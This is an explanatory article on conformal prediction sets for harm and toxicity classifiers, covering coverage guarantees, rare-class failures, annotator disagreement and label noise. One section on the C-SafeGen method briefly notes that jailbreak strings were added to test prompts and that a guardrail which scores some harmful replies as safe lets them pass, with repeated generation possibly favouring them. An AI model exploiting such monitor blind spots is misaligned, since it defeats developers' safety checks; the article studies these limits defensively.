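# Conformal prediction sets for safety classifiers and the limits of their coverage guarantees

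## How a conformal prediction set is built and what its guarantee says

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for measuring the uncertainty of a predictive model's output. It returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The set contains the correct answer with a probability that the user chooses in advance, often 90% or 95%. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the method starting in the late 1990s. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and colleagues with later making it popular in the United States. The method is attractive because its guarantee holds even if the model is poor, there are few examples, and the user doesn't know what distribution the data come from.

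Safety classifiers are a natural place to try conformal prediction. These models label a prompt, a reply or a post as harmful or not, or by type of harm, and chatbot developers and online platforms use them to decide what to block. If a classifier gives a prompt a score of 0.6 for "harmful" and therefore 0.4 for "safe", what can a user conclude?

On its own, a safety classifier's score only supports comparisons, such as that the classifier rates a prompt scored at 0.6 as more harmful than one scored at 0.5. Training does not ensure that 60% of the prompts scored at 0.6 are harmful, and the true share could be 90% or 10%. Conformal prediction uses the scores only for comparisons and gets its probabilities from a collection of examples with known labels.

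### From scores to sets

Nearly everyone who applies conformal prediction to large models uses split conformal prediction, which Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. The original version retrains the model for every candidate label of every new input, which is infeasible for a large neural network.

1. Train a classifier f, or take a finished one, and leave it unchanged from then on. Write f(x)_y for the score that it gives to label y on input x.
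2. Collect a calibration set: n labelled examples that played no part in the training.
3. For each of them compute a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly the recorded label fits the input according to the model. A common choice is 1 − f(x)_y.
4. Choose an error level α, the share of cases in which the set may miss the true label. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q, where the brackets mean rounding up. If that rank is larger than n, set q to infinity.
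5. For a new input, compute 1 − f(x)_y for every possible label and keep each label whose score is at or below q. The labels that remain are the prediction set.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) uses the score −f(x)_y instead of 1 − f(x)_y. Adding one to every score doesn't change the ranking, so the prediction sets are the same.

If n = 99 and α = 0.1, then (n+1)(1−α) = 90, and the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. If that score is 0.45, the set for the prompt above is {harmful}, because "harmful" has a nonconformity score of 0.4 and "safe" has a score of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.65, the set would include both labels, and with a threshold of 0.35, it would be empty. The same classifier output of 0.6 for "harmful" can therefore lead to three different sets, depending on how the classifier did on the calibration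 examples.

A set with one label, such as {harmful}, means that the other label fits this prompt worse than the recorded labels fit at least 90 of the 99 calibration examples. The set {safe, harmful} means that neither label fits badly enough to discard, and an operator might pass such a prompt to a human reviewer. An empty set means that both labels fit badly enough to discard. Every prompt is either safe or harmful, so an empty set always misses the correct label and counts toward the allowed error rate. An operator who has no use for empty sets can add the classifier's preferred label to them, which cannot lower coverage.

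With two labels whose scores add up to one, a given threshold never produces both empty sets and two-label sets. No set can contain both labels if the threshold is below 0.5, and every set contains at least one if it is 0.5 or higher. Which case arises depends on how the classifier's error rate compares with the chosen error level. If its preferred label is wrong in clearly fewer than 10% of cases and the user asks for 90% coverage, the threshold drops below 0.5 and some sets are empty. A 97% accurate classifier run at α = 0.1 therefore produces sets that miss the true label more often than the classifier's preferred label is wrong.

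### Why the set contains the true label

The proof is a counting argument. Let S₁ to S₉₉ be the calibration scores, and let S₁₀₀ be the nonconformity score of the new prompt with its true label. We can't compute S₁₀₀ when the prompt arrives because we don't know the true label, but the set contains that label exactly when S₁₀₀ is at or below the threshold.

If we assume for now that there are no ties, coverage occurs exactly when S₁₀₀ is among the 90 smallest of the 100 scores. In that case, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so it does not exceed the threshold, which is the 90th smallest calibration score. Otherwise, at least 90 calibration scores lie below it, so it exceeds the threshold.

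The next step assumes that the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. No other step requires an assumption about the data. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the probability of coverage is 90/100. With n calibration examples, this probability is ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is at least 1−α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n+1). Tied scores can raise the probability but not lower it.

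The formula uses n+1 because the new example is ranked along with the n calibration examples. With 100 calibration examples, using the 90th smallest score as the threshold would give a coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, just short of the 90% target. The formula uses the 91st instead, which gives 90.1%. With fewer than nine calibration examples at α = 0.1, the threshold is infinite and every prediction set contains every label.

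The guarantee does not depend on the classifier's accuracy. Even a classifier that assigns scores at random reaches 90% coverage, but its sets mostly contain both labels or are otherwise of little use. The guarantee does require calibration examples that were not used in training. A model tends to fit its training examples better than new ones, so calibrating on them would make the scores, and therefore the threshold, too low.

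Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are prompts sampled at random without replacement from a finished log. Prompts from March and June may not be exchangeable if users changed their phrasing in between. The assumption applies to input-label pairs, so the "true label" in the theorem is whatever label the annotation process would have recorded for the new prompt.

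### What the 90% is a probability of

The proof averages over the random draw of all 100 examples, the 99 used for calibration and the new one. But an operator calibrates once and then runs the system with the same threshold for months. The operator needs to know that threshold's coverage on future prompts, which depends on which examples happened to be drawn for calibration.

Coverage depends on which examples happen to be in the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent examples and continuous scores, coverage varies across calibration sets of n examples according to a Beta distribution with parameters (1−α)(n+1) and α(n+1), when (1−α)(n+1) is a whole number. For 99 examples and α = 0.1 this is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Roughly 6% of such calibration sets have a true coverage below 85%. With 999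 examples the standard deviation falls to about 1 point. Exchangeability alone is not enough for this result, because without independence the calibration scores need not settle around their long-run distribution as n grows.

The operator can reduce this risk by setting the threshold at the 95th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 90th. The chance that the threshold covers less than 90% of future prompts is then about 2.5%, but the prediction sets are larger.

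An early experiment with a spam filter, which is similar to a safety classifier, shows the scatter in practice. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) split 4,601 messages from a public collection into 2,602 for training boosted decision trees, 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing, and set the error level at 5%. Over eight random splits, the overall error ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%. Some of that spread comes from the calibration draw and some from the test sets, since 1,000 messages give only a rough estimate of an error rate.

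### Rare harms and the average over all prompts

The guarantee described so far is for marginal coverage, the probability that the set contains the true label, averaged over all inputs and calibration sets. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the weakness of this average with a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients overall. The forecasts could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right for enough older patients.

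The same problem arises for harmful prompts as for the young patients. Suppose that 2% of prompts are harmful. A procedure that always answers {safe} covers 98% of cases but misses every harmful one. Split conformal prediction can do the same if the classifier is useless and assigns every prompt a harm score of 0.02. Safe calibration examples then have a nonconformity score of 0.02, and harmful ones have a score of 0.98. About two of the 99 calibration examples should be harmful. Unless ten or more are, the 90th smallest score is 0.02, so every set is {safe} and the theorem still holds.

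Real classifiers are better than that, but the same arithmetic applies to them. A 90% coverage target allows 1,000 misses in 10,000 prompts, and only 200 of those prompts are harmful. When the share of harmful prompts is smaller than α, marginal coverage alone does not limit how many of them the sets may miss.

A stricter overall coverage target can guarantee the desired coverage among harmful prompts. Barber and colleagues note that if a method misses at most αδ of all cases, it misses at most α within any group that makes up a share δ or more. If harmful prompts are 2% of all prompts, guaranteeing 90% coverage among them this way requires an overall target of 99.8%. At that target, a finite threshold requires at least 499 calibration examples, and the prediction sets for a great many harmless prompts will probably contain both labels.

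### A threshold for each class

A less demanding repair is to calibrate each label separately. This is a form of Mondrian conformal prediction, named after the painter Piet Mondrian according to the review *Conformal Prediction* (2020). The general method allows any division of the examples into categories, which here are the labels. With n_y calibration examples that carry label y, the threshold q_y is the ⌈(n_y+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of their scores, and a new example's prediction set includes y if the example's score for y is at most q_y. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the formulas for two labels, one of them rare.

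The proof is almost the same, except that the score of a new harmful prompt is ranked only among those of the harmful calibration examples. Exchangeable examples remain exchangeable within a category, so the rank is again uniform. This gives class-conditional coverage, which here means coverage of at least 90% among harmful prompts and at least 90% among safe ones.

Vovk's spam test shows the effect. These are averages over the eight splits, at an error level of 5%:

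| | One threshold | One threshold per label |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, all messages | 5.75% | 5.11% |
| Errors, legitimate email | 3.64% | 5.10% |
| Errors, spam | 9.06% | 5.15% |
| Sets with both labels | 0.41% | 1.15% |
| Empty sets | 0.95% | 0.33% |

With a single threshold, the prediction sets omitted the correct label about two and a half times as often for spam as for legitimate email. Using a separate threshold for each class removed the gap but produced a few more sets with both labels. However, spam was not rare in this collection. The averages imply that it made up about two fifths of the test messages, and the calibration data included plenty of examples of both classes.

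Calibration examples of rare harms are scarce. *Classification uncertainty for transient gravitational-wave noise artefacts with optimised conformal prediction* (2024), which applies the method to disturbances in detector data, notes that the number of examples per label takes the place of the total, so small error levels require a bigger dataset. If 2% of prompts are harmful, a random sample of 99 contains about two harmful ones. A finite threshold at α = 0.1 requires at least nine, which takes about 450 prompts on average. With only nine, the coverage from a single draw has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and more than one draw in eight leaves it below 80%. Vovk advises against categories of fewer than about 100 examples, which at 2% means labelling some 5,000 prompts. A classifier that distinguishes a dozen types of harm needs about 100 examples of each type. *Class-Conditional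 Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) addresses this combination of many classes and limited data, which earlier work had largely overlooked.

Because the ranking takes place within each class, the mix of classes in the calibration set does not matter, and collecting extra harmful examples on purpose can save labour. But these examples have to resemble the harmful prompts that real users send, and prompts that a hired team invented for testing may not.

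The error level can differ between labels too. Vovk points out that in spam filtering, losing a legitimate email does more damage than letting some spam through. For a harm classifier, letting a harmful prompt through may do more damage than blocking a safe one, so an operator could ask for 99% coverage on harmful prompts and accept 90% on safe ones. Raising the coverage on harmful prompts from 90% to 99% increases the minimum number of harmful calibration examples from nine to 99.

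Class-conditional coverage gives the probability that a harmful prompt's set contains "harmful", but a user who sees the set {harmful} needs the probability that the prompt is harmful. Suppose 200 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, coverage is exactly 90% in each class, and every set holds one label. Then 180 harmful prompts and 980 of the 9,800 safe ones get the set {harmful}, so only about 16% of the prompts with that set are harmful.

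### Why no method covers every single input

Harmful prompts are of different kinds. Suppose that 95% are of familiar kinds that the classifier always recognises, and 5% are of an unusual kind that it always classifies as safe. Coverage among harmful prompts is then 95%, which is above the target, but coverage for the unusual kind is zero. Splitting the class into smaller groups helps until the groups have too few examples. The limit of this splitting is input-conditional coverage, which guarantees coverage of at least 1−α for each individual input.

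This cannot be achieved without further assumptions, as Vovk proved in 2012 with a version of a lemma by Lei and Wasserman. Suppose a method guarantees coverage of at least 1−α at almost every input, whatever the distribution of the data. At any input that has zero probability of turning up twice, the method must then include each possible label with probability at least 1−α. With two labels and α = 0.1, the average set holds at least 1.8 labels. A method that ignores the prompt could do as well by returning {safe, harmful} nine times out of ten and the empty set otherwise. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that this applies to every distribution of continuous inputs, so a method with this guarantee cannot give informative sets even where the data are well behaved.

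The proof starts with any prompt x and either label, say "harmful". It compares the real distribution of labelled prompts with a second distribution that is identical except that, one time in a million, the prompt is exactly x and its label is "harmful". The guarantee must hold under the second distribution too, so there the method includes "harmful" at x with probability at least 0.9. But 99 calibration examples from the second distribution include one of these altered cases with a probability of at most 99 in a million. Under the real distribution, the method must therefore include "harmful" at x with probability at least 0.9 − 0.0001. As the one in a million shrinks towards zero, the difference from 0.9 vanishes. The same argument applies to "safe".

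Prompts are strings of characters, so each has some positive probability and the theorem does not strictly apply, but this changes little in practice. If a prompt has probability p, the same argument, applied to a distribution that differs only in that prompt's label, shows that the method must include each label with probability at least 1−α−np. For nearly every prompt a person might type, np is negligible. The exception is an input that recurs often enough to have its own calibration examples, because an operator can compute a separate threshold for it.

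Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee, coverage of 1−α within every group that makes up at least a share δ of all inputs. For predictions of a numerical quantity, they prove that this gains essentially nothing over raising the overall coverage target to 1−αδ, or over a randomised variant of that approach. For groups of one prompt in a thousand and α = 0.1, that target is 99.99%, and a finite threshold requires at least 9,999 calibration examples.

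An operator can still get coverage within groups, such as languages or topics, by dividing the prompts before looking at the calibration data and setting a separate threshold for each group. Dividing the data leaves fewer calibration examples for each threshold. Lei and Wasserman obtained input-conditional coverage in the limit of large samples under smoothness assumptions, which say roughly that similar prompts have similar labels. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) is part of ongoing work on guarantees between marginal and input-conditional coverage.

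Predefined groups and smoothness assumptions both fit rare harms poorly. A new way of asking for dangerous instructions won't be on any existing list of groups. Changing a word or two can also turn a harmless prompt into a harmful one, and smoothness assumptions exclude such abrupt changes.

### Noise, shift and rival extrapolations

Everything above assumes that the recorded labels are correct and that new prompts resemble the old ones. These assumptions can fail in several ways, which affect the proof differently.

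Label noise is error or random variation in the labels recorded for inputs like those in the calibration set. For example, an annotator might click the wrong button, or two annotators might label the same joke differently. The examples may still be exchangeable. If they are, the guarantee holds for the label an annotator would record, which may not be the correct one.

Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur, while the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, a chatbot launched in a new country may receive different prompts even though the standard of harm hasn't changed. The rank of a new input's score among the calibration scores is then no longer uniform, but weighted thresholds can restore coverage if we know how much more or less frequent each kind of input has become.

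Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label. For example, a platform may rewrite its policy so that posts that used to be acceptable now count as harmful. The old calibration scores then measure how well the classifier fits a policy that no longer applies.

Rival extrapolations are rules that agree on all calibration data but give different labels to some inputs outside it. For example, two definitions of harm might give the same label to every example collected, and therefore produce the same scores and the same threshold, but disagree only on a kind of prompt that the calibration set does not contain. This disagreement does not come from annotation errors or a change in policy.

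## Prediction sets for toxic comments

Researchers who test conformal prediction on moderation data usually shuffle one collection of comments and split it into training, calibration and test parts. Shuffling makes the calibration and test comments exchangeable, so coverage should be close to its target. The open questions are how informative the prediction sets are, what happens to rare labels, and how moderators can use the sets.

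### One predictor for each type of toxicity

A comment can be obscene, insulting and threatening at once, so it may have several true labels. Örnbratt (2025), in *Applying Conformal Prediction for LLM Multi-Label Text Classification*, built a separate conformal predictor for each label and combined the labels that passed into one set. He used 159,571 Wikipedia comments that annotators had marked with any of six labels that applied: toxic, severe toxic, insult, obscene, threat and identity hate. About nine in ten comments had none of these, and he gave those a seventh label, "non-toxic". A shorter version of the experiment appeared as Örnbratt and Hallberg Szabadváry (2025), *Conformal LLM Multi-label Text Classification with Binary Relevance Approach*.

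For the classifier, Örnbratt took BERT, a small language model from 2018, and trained it further to give each label its own score between 0 and 1. He set each label's threshold by class-conditional calibration, using only the calibration comments that carry that label. For "threat", this method limits how often the prediction set for a real threat omits the label, but not how often the set for a harmless comment includes it.

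Örnbratt also compared two ways to divide a fixed supply of labelled comments. The training-heavy split used 60% of the comments for training and 15% for calibration, while the calibration-heavy split used 20% for training and 60% for calibration. Örnbratt tested both classifiers on the same tenth of the data.

Coverage on the test comments stayed close to the target for both classifiers at error levels from 0.1% to 50%. A comment counted as covered only if its set contained all of its true labels. But most comments have the single label "non-toxic", so they dominate this average. Only about 50 of the roughly 16,000 test comments are threats, so the sets could miss every one without visibly changing the overall figure.

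The comments have 1.11 true labels on average, and the toxic ones have 2.12. Örnbratt plotted set sizes at error levels of 1%, 5% and 20%, and most prediction sets held one label at each level. At 1%, the sets from the calibration-heavy split were 0.2 labels larger on average, and some contained all seven labels, including both "toxic" and "non-toxic". The extra calibration data made the thresholds more stable but didn't compensate for training the classifier on a third as many comments.

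Empty sets first appeared at an error level of 5%, in the training-heavy split, and were common in both splits at 20%. Örnbratt treats an empty set as an abstention and suggests sending the comment to a person. This is sensible, but the number of empty sets is a poor measure of how many comments are ambiguous. The classifier got all the labels right for about 92% of comments, so at a 20% error level many sets are empty because the allowed error rate is higher than the classifier's own. An operator who wants to find ambiguous comments would do better to choose a low error level and look for sets that contain contradictory labels.

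### Sixty-two threats

The training-heavy split left only 62 threats for calibration. Örnbratt wanted a guarantee for the particular calibration set he had drawn, and he used a standard inequality to get one. If the chosen error level is ε and h calibration comments carry the label, then with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, the true miss rate is at most

ε + √(ln(1/δ) / 2h).

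He set δ to 0.05. The table shows the second term, which the formula adds to the chosen error level. Örnbratt's table for the calibration-heavy split repeats the values from the training-heavy one, so the last column here is recomputed from the formula.

| Label | Calibration comments, training-heavy | Added to error level | Calibration comments, calibration-heavy | Added to error level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
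| Non-toxic | 21,515 | 0.8% | 86,052 | 0.4% |
| Toxic | 2,294 | 2.6% | 9,181 | 1.3% |
| Obscene | 1,263 | 3.4% | 5,140 | 1.7% |
| Insult | 1,200 | 3.5% | 4,740 | 1.8% |
| Severe toxic | 259 | 7.6% | 988 | 3.9% |
| Identity hate | 209 | 8.5% | 830 | 4.2% |
| Threat | 62 | 15.5% | 289 | 7.2% |

The formula cannot guarantee a miss rate below 15.5% for threats in the training-heavy split, however low the operator sets ε. Örnbratt notes that such a rate may be hard to justify in content moderation and suggests leaving rare labels to human reviewers.

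Much of the 15.5% comes from the inequality, which is loose for small error rates. The Beta distribution from the previous section gives a tighter bound if the comments are independent and the scores continuous. If the operator sets the threshold at the largest of the 62 scores, the miss rate for threats is below 4.7% with probability 95%. However, the label "threat" then goes to every comment that the classifier rates at least as threatening as the lowest-rated of the 62 threats. If the classifier rated that threat near zero, many harmless comments will get the label too.

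### Predicting which comments people will dispute

Örnbratt's sets measure how well labels fit a comment according to the classifier, but not directly whether people would disagree about it. A moderation team may want to see disputed comments even when the classifier is confident. In *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024) trained one network to predict both toxicity and disagreement.

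Their data came from Civil Comments, a commenting platform whose archive covers 2015 to 2017. They kept only comments with at least ten annotators, which left 315,685 for training, 33,611 for validation and calibration, and 38,855 for testing. A comment's disagreement score is 1 − 2|a − 0.5|, where a is the share of annotators who called it toxic. The score is 0 when annotators are unanimous, 0.6 when they split seven to three, and 1 when they split evenly.

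The network is DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. It turns each comment into a list of numbers, from which one output layer predicts the majority label and another predicts the disagreement score. Conformal prediction, with a target coverage of 90%, then turns the toxicity prediction into a set of labels and the disagreement prediction into an interval. In the simplest version, the interval's half-width is the appropriate quantile of the prediction errors on the calibration comments. If that quantile is 0.3, a predicted disagreement of 0.5 gives the interval from 0.2 to 0.8.

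A comment goes to a human moderator if its label set contains both labels or if the upper end of its interval exceeds a threshold γ. The moderator can change γ at any time without retraining or recalibration. With γ at 0.7, the comment in the example goes to a moderator, but with γ at 0.9 it goes only if its label set contains both labels.

If a comment's true disagreement is above γ but its whole interval lies below γ, the interval has missed the true value. The guarantee limits this mistake to at most about 10% of all comments. As with rare harms, the rule could still miss most of the highly disputed comments if there are few of them.

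In every variant that Villate-Castillo and colleagues tested, the prediction sets contained the majority label for between 89.7% and 90.1% of comments. Learning to predict disagreement slightly improved the toxicity classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.716 to between 0.719 and 0.725. With one threshold for both labels, the classifier misclassified about 41% of the comments with two-label sets. A separate threshold for each label lowered this to about 35% and raised the F1 score on comments with one-label sets from about 0.80 to 0.83. This suggests that the separate thresholds sent more comments to moderators, including more that the classifier had labeled correctly.

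The main reason to add a second task, predicting disagreement, is that two-label sets alone caught at most about 45% of the comments that annotators disputed. With the intervals, the researchers could choose thresholds that caught 85% or 95% of them, although catching more also sends more undisputed comments to review. A classifier can be confident about a comment that people disagree on, so the size of a label set is a poor substitute for predicting disagreement directly.

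These figures come from recorded annotations, not from a test with working moderators. Keeping only the heavily annotated comments raised the share of toxic ones from 8% to 39%, so the 90% coverage applies to that selection and might not hold for a platform's ordinary traffic. The majority label is also only one possible standard for whether a comment is toxic.

### Whose judgements the models fit

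A majority vote can hide a consistent difference between groups of annotators. Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure?*, looked for such differences in eleven models, eight trained to detect hate speech and three general language models. They used two datasets that record each annotator's gender and ethnicity. The Social Bias Inference Corpus has 44,671 messages with about three annotations each, and CREHate has 1,580 messages with about 27 each. They divided the annotators into white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women.

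Their measure starts from the Brier score, the squared difference between a model's probabilities and a label. For every annotation, they computed the score against that annotator's label and subtracted the score against the majority label. The result is zero if the annotator agrees with the majority. If the annotator disagrees, it is negative when the model's probabilities are closer to the annotator's label and positive when they are closer to the majority label. They then compared how often each outcome occurs within a group and among all annotators.

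For ten of the eleven models, each non-white group differed from the overall pattern on the Social Bias Inference Corpus more than either white group did. Urbinati and colleagues conclude that the models are less certain about the judgements of non-white people, and that ordinary performance scores do not show this. The F1 scores showed a different pattern, with the models predicting women's labels better in 15 of 22 comparisons.

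The results on CREHate, the second dataset, support the conclusion only in part. Non-white women had the largest difference for seven of the eleven models, but non-white men had the smallest for ten. The eleventh model's figures are identical to another model's figures for the first dataset, which looks like a copying error.

The measure also makes the result hard to interpret. How often the outcome is zero depends only on how often annotators agree with the majority, so it is the same for every model. Some of the difference between groups therefore comes from the annotators and would remain even if the models had no bias. Groups that supply few of the annotations also tend to differ more from the total by chance.

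Urbinati and colleagues use the idea of a conformity score but describe no calibration set, threshold or prediction sets, so their method has no coverage guarantee. The proof for standard conformal prediction requires exchangeability, so their statement that conformal estimates remain valid when the data distribution changes is wrong for the standard method. Their results are best read as a comparison of how models treat dissenting annotators. They don't show how often prediction sets would miss the labels of a particular group, which one could measure by computing coverage separately for each group's annotations.

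### From a set to a decision

A platform could allow comments with the set {safe}, block those with the set {harmful}, and refer those with both labels or none to a person. The coverage guarantee doesn't ensure that this rule works well. When harm is rare, most comments with the set {harmful} may be safe. In the earlier example, only 16% of them were harmful. The platform might then refer those comments to a person too, or limit their spread while they wait for review.

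The automatic decisions can be less than 90% accurate even when coverage is 90%, because a set with both labels always contains the true one and so never counts as an error. Suppose 30% of comments get both labels, none get an empty set, and coverage is exactly 90%. The errors, which make up 10% of all comments, then all fall on the 70% that get a single label, so one in seven of the automatic decisions is wrong.

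The outcome for a referred comment depends on the reviewer, who may or may not see the prediction set. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested how these sets affect people's decisions. They recruited 600 participants for three tasks: naming the occupation of a person in a photograph, naming it from a short biography, and recognising the emotion in a voice recording. None of the tasks involved moderation. The researchers divided the participants in each task evenly between four conditions. A control group had no help, and participants in the other three conditions saw prediction sets with a 90% coverage target. The first type of set used a single conformal threshold for everyone. The second used a separate threshold for each age group or gender, which equalises coverage between groups. The third, which is not conformal, fixed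 the average set size.

The sets usually made people more accurate, but they helped more with some groups than others. For photographs of younger people, sets from a single threshold raised the odds of a correct answer by 34%, compared with 8% for photographs of older people. Separate thresholds widened the gap, raising the odds by 37% for younger people and lowering them by 9% for older people, though the decrease was not statistically significant.

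The table compares the two conformal methods. The benefit ratio divides the odds ratio for the group that gained most by the odds ratio for the group that gained least, so a ratio of 1 means that all groups benefited equally.

| Task | Largest gap in average set size, one threshold | Same, separate thresholds | Benefit ratio, one threshold | Same, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.75 labels | 3.16 labels | 1.26 | 1.51 |
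| Biographies | 0.03 labels | 0.43 labels | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Voices | 0.07 labels | 0.71 labels | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to set size. The method has to add labels to a difficult group's sets to bring coverage up to 90%, and larger sets help people less. It can remove labels from an easy group's sets. They recommend that practitioners equalise set sizes instead. They didn't test a method designed to do this, so their evidence is a correlation across nine combinations of task and method.

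With only the labels "safe" and "harmful", the same mechanism could have a harsher effect. The only larger set is {safe, harmful}, so the reviewer learns only that the case is hard. If an operator sets separate thresholds for two languages and the classifier is worse in one of them, people who write in that language will wait for human review more often, and their reviewers will get less help. Equal coverage can still be worthwhile, because without it the automatic decisions may be wrong more often in that language, but the experiment shows that it isn't enough to make the outcomes fair.

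### Bounds on the rate of unsafe output

A chatbot developer may want to promise that unsafe replies are rare overall, rather than label each text. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) gives a method for this that uses a guardrail model, a safety classifier that estimates from a prompt and reply the probability that the reply is safe. The risk of a reply is one minus that probability.

C-SafeGen checks a reply as the language model writes it. Whenever the model finishes a claim, roughly a sentence or a line, the guardrail scores the text so far. If the risk is too high, the program deletes the claim and the model tries again. If the model gets stuck, the program alters the model's stored intermediate results so that it writes something different.

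The guarantee comes from running the whole system on a set of calibration prompts and averaging the risk of the replies. A statistical inequality then adds a margin that depends on the number of prompts and the chosen confidence level. For example, an average risk of 5% on 500 prompts gives an upper bound between 7% and 8% at 95% confidence. The inequalities in Kang and colleagues' proof limit the average risk over replies, although their theorem is worded as if it limited the risk of each reply. A few replies can therefore be very unsafe even when the average is low. The inequalities also assume that calibration prompts and future prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution.

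A second theorem works in the other direction, starting from the highest average risk the developer will accept. The developer tests many settings of the system, correcting for the number of tests. With the chosen confidence, every setting that passes keeps the average risk below that limit.

The researchers tested two Llama language models on two public collections of harmful requests, adding strings of characters designed to make the models comply. With the limit set at 0.10, the average risk on test prompts stayed below it in every setting they tried. C-SafeGen also had lower risk than the alternatives, which included generating ten replies and choosing the safest. Generating ten replies took more than 40 seconds per prompt, while C-SafeGen took about seven, or under five when it reused stored computations.

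The guardrail itself estimates all of these risks, in both calibration and testing. If it scores some kind of harmful reply as safe, such replies lower the measured risk and pass the check during writing. Repeated attempts may even favour them, because the model keeps generating replies until one passes. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the quality of the guardrail, and that new kinds of queries or attacks may compromise safety. A developer could replace the guardrail's scores with human labels for the calibration replies. This would take more work, but the bound would then apply to the rate at which people judge replies unsafe.

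A coverage guarantee bounds a risk, the average of a loss that is 1 when the prediction set misses the true label and 0 otherwise. Conformal risk control generalises this to other losses. Villate-Castillo and colleagues tried both methods, and their loss for conformal risk control was the share of true labels that the set misses. Each comment has one true label, so the average of that loss is the miss rate, and the two methods gave almost identical results.

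An operator can use a comment's prediction set to decide whether to send that comment to a reviewer. A bound of 8% on average risk applies to the whole system, so it can help a developer decide whether to release the system, but it does not identify which replies are unsafe.

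## Calibration labels that are wrong or disputed

When annotators make mistakes or disagree, the coverage guarantee still holds for the labels they would record, but an operator usually wants the sets to contain the correct labels. Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, studied when a threshold computed from recorded labels still gives sets that cover the correct ones.

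### Labels that flip at random

Suppose there are two labels, and each recorded label is wrong with probability ε, whatever the prompt. The recorded label of a new prompt is then the right one with probability 1−ε and the wrong one with probability ε. Since the flip has nothing to do with the prediction set,

noisy coverage = (1−ε) × clean coverage + ε × P(the wrong label is in the set).

Conformal prediction sets the noisy coverage, and we can solve for the clean coverage:

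clean coverage = (noisy coverage − ε × P(the wrong label is in the set)) / (1−ε).

If 10% of labels are flipped (ε = 0.1), coverage of the noisy labels is 0.9, and the wrong label appears in 20% of the sets, then clean coverage is (0.9 − 0.1 × 0.2)/0.9, or about 0.978. The sets miss the correct label in about 2% of cases, although the operator allowed 10%. A flipped label usually fits its prompt badly, so it adds a high nonconformity score to the calibration set and raises the threshold. The higher threshold increases coverage by making the sets larger.

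Noisy coverage is a weighted average of how often the sets contain the right label and how often they contain the wrong one. Clean coverage therefore exceeds noisy coverage exactly when the sets contain the right label more often than the wrong one. With a 90% target and 10% of labels flipped, clean coverage would fall below the target, to (0.9 − 0.095)/0.9, or 0.894, if 95% of the sets contained the wrong label. This would require single-label sets to contain the wrong label more often than the right one. Even if every set contained the wrong label, clean coverage would be 0.889, so random flips at this rate can put it only about one percentage point below the target.

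Einbinder and colleagues state that, with any number of labels, the sets cover the clean label at least at the target rate if noise makes nonconformity scores more likely to exceed any given threshold. For classification, it is enough that the noise moves the label probabilities closer to equal without changing their order, and that the sets contain the most likely labels. An operator cannot check the general condition directly, because the clean scores are unknown.

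One experiment tested the effect of label noise on CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 annotators each. It calibrated prediction sets on a single annotator's labels, which differed from the majority label on about 5% of the images, and measured how often the sets contained the majority label. At a 90% target, coverage of the majority label was about 93%, compared with 90% after calibration on majority labels. The sets were also larger. For one photograph of a car, calibration on majority labels gave {car}, while calibration on the single annotator's labels gave {car, ship, cat}.

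### When the classifier repeats the annotators' mistakes

Real annotation errors are rarely random. People miss subtle threats more often than open ones. A more general formula covers any pattern of errors with two labels. On prompts with a correct recorded label, clean and noisy coverage are the same, so the whole difference comes from the mislabelled prompts:

clean coverage − noisy coverage = (share of mislabelled prompts) × (R − W),

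where R is how often the sets for mislabelled prompts contain the right label, and W is how often they contain the wrong one. The formula also holds for more than two labels, if W refers to the label the annotator recorded. In the photograph experiment, a gain of 3 points from 5% mislabelled images means that R was about 60 points higher than W. The classifier mostly agreed with the majority where the single annotator did not.

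The sign changes when the classifier makes the same mistakes as the annotators. Suppose 5% of all prompts are subtly harmful, annotators label them safe, and a classifier trained on similar labels gives all of them the set {safe}. Then R is 0 and W is 1, so a noisy coverage of 90% corresponds to a clean coverage of 85%, and all of the lost coverage is on harmful prompts.

*Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, reports an experiment on 60,000 artificial examples in ten classes, with 5% of the labels corrupted in both the training and calibration data. When the researchers flipped labels uniformly at random, coverage of the true labels rose from 90% to around 94% for a classifier given the true probabilities of the noisy labels. Coverage also rose when they mixed up classes that are easy to confuse. But when they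 changed labels of the rarest classes to the most frequent one, coverage fell below the target. The researchers note that this pattern is common in medicine, where annotators may mark a rare abnormal case as normal. Moderation data with a few harmful comments among many safe ones is prone to the same error.

The 2022 version argues that correcting for label noise is unnecessary except in pathological cases, but it also proves that for any kind of noise there is some nonconformity score for which noisy calibration lowers coverage. The 2024 version claims only that coverage is conservative when noise makes the labels more variable. This narrower claim fits the evidence better, since annotators who overlook rare harms make the labels less varied.

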